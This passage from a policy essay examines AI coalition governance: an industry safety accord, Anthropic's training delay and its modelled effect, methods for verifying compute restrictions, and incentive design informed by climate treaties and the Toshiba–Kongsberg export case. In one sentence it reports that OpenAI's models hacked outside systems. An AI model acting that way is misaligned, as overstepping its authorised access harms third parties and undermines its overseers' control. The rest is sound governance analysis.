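The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

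A company with weak limits could pass every audit under the Accord, because the four layers cover whether a company's controls work as intended, and each company still decides how strict those controls should be. The layers also don't include the slowdown that was the point of Amodei's plan. Huang opposed a slowdown in September and signed the Accord less than three weeks later, which suggests that it required much less than the plan. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

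The layers address a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team is harder to ignore than the safety team alone. But the executives who ignored a warning also have some influence over what reaches the board, and nobody outside the company can penalise them under the Accord.

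The clearest evidence of compliance comes from Anthropic, which has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company. But it had promised to do so 17 days before it signed the Accord, so little of this can be credited to the Accord. Anthropic's promise may instead have influenced the Accord. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Six companies committed to outside evaluation in the Accord less than three weeks after Anthropic's promise, which fits his account, although the summer's accidents would also have pushed them to do so.

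Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a drawback in this strategy. A company has more influence over others when it is ahead, so Anthropic competes for the lead, and others then race harder as well as more carefully. He thinks the extra care does not make up for the harder racing, because he considers even the best current practices far from adequate.

### Six weeks' delay and what it buys

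On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision.

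The timing made it a harder test than most, because Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public only eleven days earlier and now had outside shareholders to satisfy. They seem to have taken it well, since Parekh relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% on the news. Either investors expected the delay to cost little, or they liked something else in the announcement.

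*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside every leading company, and would let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will observe a 14-day version of this waiting period on its own, as an experiment.

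Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. He used a model of how AI speeds up AI research, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's inputs are very uncertain, so it produces a wide range of possible dates. The median postponement is 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

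The effect is so small because Anthropic's research does not stop. Its existing models can go on writing code and running experiments, and only one training run starts late. A waiting period has more effect because it comes back with every new model:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
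| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are also medians, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate delays to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37, between two and three times the length of each wait. The delays would be longer if researchers could not keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

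Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a rougher calculation without a model. If there are six more generations of Claude before the point of no return, and nothing useful happens during any of the waits, waiting 14 days each time adds up to 84 days.

A company that acts alone gives up a lot for a short delay. Anthropic may fall up to six weeks behind its competitors, and the world gains perhaps three days. But this comparison leaves out what the company does with the time. If better security prevents a theft, the benefit could be far greater than a few days' delay, provided that thieves can't steal an equally dangerous model from a less careful competitor.

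People disagree strongly about whether a developer should hold back even if its competitors don't. Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argues the opposite. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast, and only 60% when a competitor does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. But every developer can reason this way, and if each believes that it is the careful one, all of them will race. Another commenter wondered whether the delay was real, or whether Anthropic had just finished one training run and needed its chips for other work. Evaluators inside the company might be able to answer that.

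Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most in the usual case. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, but he has also argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By the estimates above, his own waiting period would add less than half a year.

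Anthropic's calls for regulation have also brought accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules that would protect it from competitors. Amodei acknowledged these accusations in his September essay. They have some basis, since a small developer would find compulsory audits and resident evaluators harder to afford than a company that has just raised $81 billion. But Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes letting companies escape liability for harm just because they obeyed the rules. A company seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite. The plan's waiting period would also most disadvantage the leading company, which at present is often Anthropic.

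Any coalition leader who proposes common limits will meet the same suspicion, and can best answer it by accepting the limits first. Anthropic has done this for 14 of the proposed 60 to 90 days and has left the rest to legislation that would also bind its competitors.

### Restraint by a Chinese developer

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test, so Moonshot accepted weaker performance in at least one area for the sake of safety.

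No agreement required Moonshot to do this, and it was competing with American companies that had better chips. A coalition of democracies would probably count a Chinese developer as an outsider, and in the earlier models, outsiders never restrict their AI. Moonshot's choice suggests that this assumption is too pessimistic for some dangers, perhaps because a model that helps criminals also harms its maker's country and reputation.

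Because the restriction is in the training data, Moonshot could not easily reverse it under sudden pressure. Such a restriction is weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights, as Chinese developers often do, because anyone with the data and enough chips can then try to teach the model what the developer left out.

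## What verification can show about a member's restrictions

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test whether dangerous knowledge is missing from the model. Members of a compute coalition would mostly keep their best models private, so their partners would need other evidence. The partners would want to know how much compute a member has, what the member runs on it, whether its restrictions are in force, and whether it has a secret second programme. Answering one of these questions helps only a little with the others, since a member could declare every chip it owns and still have switched off a safety filter.

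*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares what states can verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. According to the survey, states can already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, because a shared institution normally shows its members how it uses them. They cannot yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but probably could after the five years. A compute coalition would both pool chips and restrict their use, so its members could verify contributions to the pool years before they could verify compliance with the restrictions.

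In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) also found that most verification methods need years of development. But they argue that access can often replace missing technology. For example, a government that lets inspectors into its data centres doesn't need chips that can prove their location.

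| Question | Methods a coalition could start soon | Methods that need development |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute does a member have? | Chip registries, sales records, inspectors, cameras | Chips that prove their location |
| What runs on it? | Workload records and outside auditors | Re-running samples of the work, electrical sensors, tamper-proof processors |
| Are the restrictions in force? | Evaluators inside the company, interviews, whistleblowers | Proof that the model under test is the one in use |
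| Is there a hidden programme? | Chip tracking, satellites, spies, whistleblowers | Better remote monitoring of compute |

### Counting the chips

Most verification schemes start with chips because chips are physical objects and because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, developers can't build advanced AI without them. Data and algorithms matter too, but anyone can copy them.

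Inspectors would first locate the chips through sales records, members' declarations and visits to factories and data centres. A registry would then list each chip's owner and location, and cameras and repeat visits would show whether any chip had left. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in.

Later chips could do part of the verification themselves. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was near the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so the method's reliability depends on how well that key is protected.

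A registry also depends on finding the chips that are already missing. Epoch AI's upper estimate of the compute smuggled into China is more than five times its lower estimate. The uncertainty would be much smaller among allies, who can mostly buy the chips openly.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

A large training run is fairly easy to define because it needs so many chip-hours. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a limit on the number of calculations in a run, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Inspectors could enforce this limit without knowing everything a data centre did. Suppose a member has 100,000 chips, or 876 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden run would take 100 million. Once the member has accounted for 89% of its chip-hours, too few remain for the run.

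The simplest way to account for a company's compute is to keep records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every AI company log each piece of work with its purpose and the chip-hours it used, so that the public can see what share of compute goes to making AI more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20% when the company slows down. They argue that the basic version of their method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%.

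An auditor can test the records by re-running a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. This requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak what it processes, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to achieve. Amodo, a hardware company, describes its pilot of a re-running system in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot covers a single rack of Nvidia chips.

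Electrical sensors could check the records without access to the work itself. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current that a chip drew while idle, training a model and answering users' requests. A monitor that had learned only the permitted patterns detected all 188 episodes of forbidden training that Kimpson hid among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

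This is better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought such measurements would probably be hard to use against a determined state. But one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips, so inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. The monitor also needs a genuine recording of permitted work to learn from. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss forbidden training without any sign of failure.

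A more ambitious method places a secure processor beside each AI chip to record what the chip does and certify that record to others. The processor sits in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

Inspectors would have to make sure that the devices left the factory intact. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random 1 in every 1,000. If a cheat slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, each has a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all are left out is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so the inspectors have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

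| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

These figures assume that the test always detects a compromised device. If it detects only half of them, the 63% falls to 39%. Sampling therefore works well against a member that needs thousands of chips for a secret training run, but it gives almost no protection against the theft of a finished model, which Aarne and Petrie think might take only one compromised device.

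### Why the restrictions are harder to check than the chips

Many safety restrictions use almost no compute. A data centre draws about the same current whether or not a filter is blocking dangerous answers, and a developer that skips an outside review before releasing a model uses no extra chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* similarly argues that knowing the amount of compute in a training run, or the split between training and use, probably won't be enough to verify an agreement.

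Members would first have to turn each restriction into something that an inspector can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes up this task, among others, for the two governments. For example, an outside team can confirm the claim "An outside team had the final model for 30 days before release", while "We test our models carefully" is too vague to check.

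What inspectors can verify also depends on how often the restricted action happens. A developer releases only a few models a year, so inspectors can check the review of each one. A rule that a person must approve an AI system's riskier actions may apply thousands of times a day, which is too often to check every case but well suited to sampling. If a member skips the approval 500 times and inspectors examine a random 1% of the actions, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one breach. But they can sample only logged actions, and some copies of the system may be running elsewhere, unlogged.

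That is a serious gap, because a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. To check a limit on use, inspectors have to know about every copy and monitor it. Scher and Thiergart see most promise in keeping the weights inside a few very secure data centres and monitoring those closely. This would suit a coalition that runs its models on shared chips, but not one whose members hold their own copies.

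Partners could also test the model itself. They would need to know that they were testing the model the member uses, that the tests revealed neither side's secrets, and that they measured the right thing. Some existing chips can run a model in a protected area that accepts only code both sides have approved, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that these chips would withstand an attack by a well-funded state. They worry more about the tests, because the science of evaluating AI is still young. A low score in biology is decent evidence that a developer removed material about pathogens, but no test of a finished model can show whether its developer waited for an outside review.

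People provide the best evidence about many of a member's restrictions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the outside evaluators the company has promised to bring in would verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor measures such as how much AI research its AI does and how well people oversee its agents. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work beside the staff and can question them would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Scher and Thiergart also rate interviews and whistleblower programmes highly, because these methods have worked in other fields and can test almost any claim.

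Evaluators could start within months, while the hardware may take years. But the company decides which evaluators to let in and can ask them to leave, unless a law or the coalition's terms prevent it. Whistleblowers don't need an invitation, but they need to know the terms, believe that their colleagues are breaking them, and have somewhere safe to report it.

### Looking for a hidden programme

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. States can search for other sites without permission, using satellites and spies, but Harack and colleagues expect these to reveal only general information about another country's activities, such as its investment in chips and power supply. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute.

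Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret buildings. A covert data centre may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a hidden programme could consist of many small buildings instead of one large one. The supply chain is much narrower because few companies can make advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie would combine the two approaches by keeping a registry of factories, chips and data centres and having national intelligence agencies report suspected violations to an international body, much as they do for nuclear weapons.

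Allies might be reluctant to spy on one another, and doing so could weaken the trust that holds their coalition together. They can reduce the need for spying by giving each other wide access, which is easier for them than for enemies. They have no such access to the outsider. Verification within the coalition doesn't show members how fast the outsider is moving, although fear of the outsider would tempt them most to loosen their restrictions.

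### What a short detection lag does to incentives

Verification makes cheating less attractive mainly by shortening the detection lag. Suppose two members have equal compute and their restrictions slow each of them by 40%. If one secretly drops its restrictions, it does a full month's work each month while its partner does 0.6. After a year it has gained 4.8 months of work on its partner, but if the partner finds out after one month and responds immediately, the gain is only 0.4 months, or about 12 days. In Aarne and Petrie's stability condition, the smaller gain lowers the cheater's chance of winning and makes the breach less likely to be worthwhile.

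The partner's response takes time as well. A sensor may raise an alarm in three seconds, but somebody has to investigate it, hear the member's explanation and persuade the other governments. If that takes six months, the member has gained 2.4 months of work, and a faster sensor would make no difference. A coalition would probably gain more by agreeing beforehand on what counts as proof than by cutting the alarm time from an hour to a second.

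A short lag does less to stop a member that loosens its restrictions out of fear. Such a member wants to be stronger against the outsider, and the extra capability makes it stronger whether or not its partners know. The partners can remove the incentive only with a response that harms the member more than the extra capability helps it.

But verification can prevent some breaches of this kind by reassuring members. If B in the earlier example can see that A and C are keeping the terms, it has less reason to loosen its own restrictions first, and a cascade may never start. Among allies, this reassurance may be worth more than catching cheats. It can work even with fairly weak evidence, because a member that wants to be believed will help the inspectors.

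### Detecting breaches or blocking them

The methods so far rely on others to notice when a member breaks the terms, but hardware could also prevent the breach. Scher and Thiergart favour a simple version, which limits how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. A group of 128 could exchange data quickly among themselves and still run a model that answers users' questions, but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. A secure processor could also block any work that breaks the coalition's rules.

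If an agreement that only detects breaches collapses, every member already has unrestricted compute, so the race resumes immediately. No member starts far ahead, so the first to cheat gains little. If an agreement that blocks breaches collapses because one member has found a way to unlock its chips, that member can use them freely while its partners' chips remain locked.

Suppose partners discover a breach after one month under both detection and hardware blocking, but under blocking they need another six months to unlock or replace their own chips. The cheat then gains 0.4 months of work under detection and 2.8 months under blocking, seven times as much. On these numbers, blocking deters better only if a member has less than a one-in-seven chance of getting round the lock. A good lock might well be that hard to get round, but its designers would have to anticipate attacks that nobody has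 tried yet.

Permanent locks on chips are more dangerous when an outsider could suddenly pull ahead, because the members would then want to release their chips quickly. They would have to agree in advance on who could order the release. Some members might also suspect that the lock's designer had kept a way to control it. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, one from each of two blocs, that shuts down if their outputs differ. Each bloc could then trust the device without trusting the other bloc. The second processor might raise the cost of the security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

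### The tracking scheme in Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026 to illustrate a set of policies called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. The forecasting group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the two countries would check on each other:

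1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and both countries send inspectors to make sure that these go only to licensed customers.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and look for the large data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has interfered with it.

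According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories and large buyers would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips, much as with other regulated goods.

The missing 1.5% is a lot of compute, about 257,000 of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted. That is less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips smuggled into China alone, so the plan's inspectors would have to find most of those smuggled chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme with the chips they missed would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. That figure depends on how fast algorithms improve, because better algorithms make the same chips more dangerous.

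The monitoring equipment for the whitesites does not exist yet. *Introducing Plan A* puts it one to two years away. Friedman is much less hopeful in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, noting that by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm the shutdown. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

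Friedman also reports the plan's own estimate of about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The plan's estimates therefore suggest that politics is likely to cause trouble before the hidden chips do.

### Evidence that nobody wants to act on

Supporters of Plan A call its verification "trustless" because it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman objects that the two sides would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. The people responsible for all of these would have interests of their own. If an auditor can't explain 3% of a company's chip-hours, the cause may be a bookkeeping error or part of a secret project. A government that depends on the company will be inclined to accept that it was an error.

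Inspections also expose secrets, because the more a state reveals to prove its compliance, the more its rivals learn about its weapons, companies and spies. Harack and colleagues regard this as the central political difficulty for some agreements. They propose testing sensitive records in a data centre that both sides have checked and releasing only the result. The essay *total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, acknowledges that full research transparency would require companies to give up enormously valuable trade secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. The author expects a more limited system of outside audits.

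Secrecy is a smaller problem between allies, but the members' companies would still compete for customers, and an inspector who had seen inside all of them would be a very attractive target for the outsider's spies.

The hardest case for verification is a breach by a pivotal member. Even if inspectors prove beyond doubt that B has dropped its restrictions, B knows that expelling it would turn the coalition's lead into a tie with the outsider, at 30 units of capability each.

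Proof may even make matters worse. While A and C only suspected B, they could avoid the question. After a formal report, they have to act or openly do nothing. If they do nothing, C learns that the terms don't bind a member the others need, and might then ask for the same freedom.

The inspectors' report is more useful while the coalition is well ahead. If the outsider had only 20 units instead of 30, A and C could expel B and still lead by 30 to 20, so B would have to take their complaint seriously. So early on, a coalition can punish breaches that it will have to tolerate later. This is a reason to start inspections before the race is close, even with crude methods. Penalties milder than expulsion would also help, if the members had agreed on them in advance.

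The other members of a coalition of democracies might never be in that position towards the United States. But if evaluators found that an American laboratory had dropped a restriction, Japan or Germany could still use the information to keep the unrestricted system off their own networks, ask what tests it had passed, and prepare for an accident they would not otherwise have expected.

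## Side payments, membership benefits and penalties

Inspectors can show who has broken a coalition's terms, but members also need a reason to comply. Members can pay one another to comply, reserve benefits for those that do, or penalise those that leave or cheat. Economists have compared these methods mostly for climate agreements. As with AI safety restrictions, each country bears the full burden of its own restraint while all countries share the benefit, and no world government can force a country to take part.

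### Why voluntary agreements stay small

In a 1983 study of price cartels, Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a group will last. A group is *internally stable* if no member would gain by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would gain by joining. Scott Barrett and others applied these tests to environmental treaties in the 1990s. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early models typically predicted only two or three signatories unless countries had some extra incentive.

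A simple model shows where the number comes from. Suppose all countries are alike, each unit of restraint by one country benefits every country by b, and supplying q units costs a country cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone supplies b/c units, the point at which the cost of one more unit equals the benefit to that country. A coalition of k members counts the benefit to all k, so each member supplies k times as much, or kb/c.

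A member that leaves cuts its own restraint by (k − 1)b/c. Each of the other k − 1 members also cuts its restraint by b/c, because it has one fewer partner to consider. Total restraint falls by 2(k − 1)b/c, so the leaver loses 2(k − 1)b²/c in benefits but saves (k² − 1)b²/2c in costs. The coalition therefore holds only if 4(k − 1) is at least k² − 1. Dividing both sides by k − 1 gives 4 ≥ k + 1, so k is at most 3.

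| Members | What a leaver loses | What it saves | Its better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Stay |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 | Leave |
| 10 | 18 | 49.5 | Leave |

The table sets b and c to 1. A coalition of three is also externally stable, because a fourth country would lose 1.5 by joining. The limit is three regardless of how many countries there are or how much they value restraint. With ten countries, each would get 50 if all of them cooperated and 9.5 if none did. With a coalition of three, each member gets 11.5 and each of the seven outsiders gets 15.5.

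The result depends on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. If it thought its exit would end the agreement, it would compare the 50 it gets by staying with the 9.5 it would get after a collapse, and stay. Grabisch and colleagues describe a rival school of theory that makes this assumption and finds that all countries can remain in the agreement. The threat of collapse isn't very believable, since the nine remaining members would get 41.5 each by continuing without the country that left.

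### What payments and penalties change

In this model, a coalition of ten would last only if each member lost at least another 31.5 by leaving. Side payments can't create that extra loss for every member when the members are identical, because all ten want to leave and paying one to stay gives the member who pays even more reason to go.

Side payments can work when members differ in how much they gain from cooperation. If A gains a great deal from B's restraint and B gains little, A can pay B enough to stay and still benefit. Some division of the gains will keep every member in if the coalition as a whole gets more than the sum of what each member would get by leaving alone. In *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 world regions as the climate approached a tipping point, a temperature beyond which damage may jump. Coalitions whose members shared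 their gains were larger and lasted longer than those that made no payments, especially near the tipping point.

Benefits reserved for members and penalties on outsiders can hold a coalition together even when its members are identical, because they make joining better than staying out. William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposes the best-known design, in which members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries that stay out. Most sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, but a small tariff can benefit the members, which gives them a reason to carry out the threat.

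In Nordhaus's model of 15 regions, coalitions without a penalty were stable only if they did very little. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in nearly every region. With a price of $100, many stayed out even when the tariff reached 10%. This may be because four times the restraint costs sixteen times as much, as in the simple model above, while a 10% tariff costs a non-member the same whatever the members have agreed to do. A penalty that supports mild restraint can therefore fail completely when the restraint is severe, as it would be with AI restrictions that take away 40% of a member's capability.

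Cai and colleagues compared penalties on non-members with benefits reserved for members, such as shared technology and lower tariffs. Penalties and benefits of equal strength supported coalitions of similar size. Penalties reduced emissions more, but benefits left the regions better off in total. Penalties did less good when members bore half of the losses they imposed. Combining penalties with benefits worked best.

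The simulation also gives a reason not to rely on fear of disaster to hold a coalition together. In it, India left the coalition in about 2046, when warming reached 2°C and the tipping point became possible. The danger made regions more cautious, but it also gave them more to gain from other regions' caution, and the second effect was stronger.

### Where AI differs from carbon

A lead over the outsider can disappear all at once, whereas every ton of carbon does about the same harm. In the earlier example with 15 units of compute, B's departure eliminated the coalition's whole lead. By leaving, B would lose the full benefit of that lead, much as if the agreement had collapsed. A coalition just large enough to lead might therefore keep more than three members if B values the lead and has no better option.

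But B may well have a better option outside the coalition. A member that leaves a compute coalition can take its chips to the outsider, which may pay for them, whereas a country that leaves a climate treaty just emits more. An AI developer's restrictions also become a greater burden as the outsider catches up, while in the climate model the burden depends only on how much a country cuts emissions.

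The most serious gap in both stability tests is that they cover only whether a country would gain by leaving, on the assumption that members keep their promises. A member that secretly loosens its restrictions keeps every benefit of membership and pays no tariff. Making membership more valuable can therefore lead countries to cheat secretly instead of leaving openly, unless the benefits depend on passing inspections. If membership is worth 20 to a country, and cheating carries a 30% chance of being caught and shut out, the threat deters only breaches worth less than 6.

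AI does have one advantage over carbon, because a coalition can withhold chips and models but nobody can withhold a cooler climate.

### Two designs for AI

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review the incentives researchers have suggested for AI treaties and consider shared benefits and trade the most promising. They cite a study that found treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Under one proposal they review, an international body would certify countries that meet safety standards, and those countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

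The MIRI Technical Governance Team has proposed a more forceful agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial purposes. Richer members would share costs and give technical help to poorer ones, and the founders would do much of the monitoring in the early years, when it is most expensive. Non-members would face import bans on their AI services and lose access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Any country, member or not, that seemed to be moving towards superintelligence would face "protective actions" that escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

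A member that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and the protective actions would still apply to it afterwards. These terms would penalise leaving, and Grabisch and colleagues find that such a penalty can make larger coalitions stable. The terms would also stop a departing member from taking its compute to a rival, if anyone could enforce them.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei relies more on attracting members. Democracies would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, spread the economic benefits of AI, and defend one another with AI-powered cyberdefences, drones and shared intelligence. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards.

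| | MIRI Technical Governance Team | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The United States and China, with others | Democracies with similar values |
| What members get | Supervised compute, technical help, shared costs | Chips, equipment, economic benefits, mutual defence |
| What others face | Import bans, no advanced chips, sanctions and possibly sabotage | No chips or equipment for adversaries |
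| What happens to a leaver | It winds down its large clusters over 12 months | The essay sets no terms |

The penalties in MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would be most credible against small countries. Any inspection of a suspected site requires the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. Each would probably learn of a large breach by the other anyway, through its own intelligence work. But the only real penalty for either would be whatever the other chose to do, and seizing a nuclear power's chips could start a war.

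The MIRI team cites two precedents for penalties: North Korea, which suffered severe sanctions after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran, whose nuclear programme other states have repeatedly sabotaged. North Korea is an awkward precedent because it built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. The team argues that a single superintelligence could be enough for a catastrophe, so by its own reasoning, penalties aren't enough unless they stop countries from leaving.

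Amodei's coalition has a different weakness, because a country that leaves keeps the chips it already owns, whereas the operator of a supervised cluster can refuse a customer at short notice. The coalition could still cut off new deliveries, and that threat matters while AI compute is growing quickly. If the world's AI compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, a country that gets no new chips loses about 70% of its share within a year. Mutual defence may give members a stronger reason to stay, since a small country can't easily replace a powerful ally.

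A common objection to exclusive blocs is that they intensify the rivalry they are meant to win. A government that expects to be shut out has more reason to build its own chip industry and less reason to restrain its AI. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) gives fear of pushing China into making its own chips as one reason Washington has hesitated to stop selling it chips. The offer of later membership would do little to reassure Beijing, because members would have to reject AI-powered repression, a condition China's government is unlikely to accept.

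Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a closed group can't verify what happens in the countries it leaves out, and that those countries have little reason to respect rules they didn't help write, even though an engineered disease would threaten them too. He points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was designed for rivals as well as friends.

These criticisms are strongest if the plan is only to form a bloc of democracies. Amodei's September proposals also called for coordination with authoritarian governments, and a bloc with a secure lead would have something to offer them. But the MIRI agreement would include China from the start, so it could offer Chinese leaders a benefit for restraint before they had spent years preparing to do without that benefit.

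### Milling machines for Leningrad

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Without a treaty, the members agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, and each government enforced them on its own companies. Every ally gave up sales to preserve a shared lead, but a company that sold restricted goods anyway kept the profit while exposing the whole alliance to the risk.

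In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The first four machines sold for about $17 million. Toshiba Machine got them past Japanese officials by describing them as a simpler model.

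A former employee of the trading firm involved in the sale reported it to COCOM in December 1985, about three years after the first deliveries. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and dropped the matter. The Japanese police acted only in 1987, after the United States had pressed the case with further evidence.

A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about a thousandth of what the first four machines had brought in, and gave two executives suspended sentences. The chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years, and barred their parent companies from most federal contracts for the same period. The Senate had earlier voted to ban all Toshiba products, but American companies that used Toshiba parts lobbied for a milder penalty.

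The penalties led Japan to raise the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and to hire more inspectors. They couldn't get the machines back from Leningrad. Experts dispute how much the machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter, because the submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

The United States punished the companies, which had valuable American customers to lose, and kept Japan and Norway as allies. A compute coalition could similarly exclude a developer from its members' markets, which would be easier than expelling the developer's country. This works best when a company has cheated without its government's approval, because a government that ordered its developers to loosen their restrictions can also compensate them for the lost sales.

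### Promises to share the winnings

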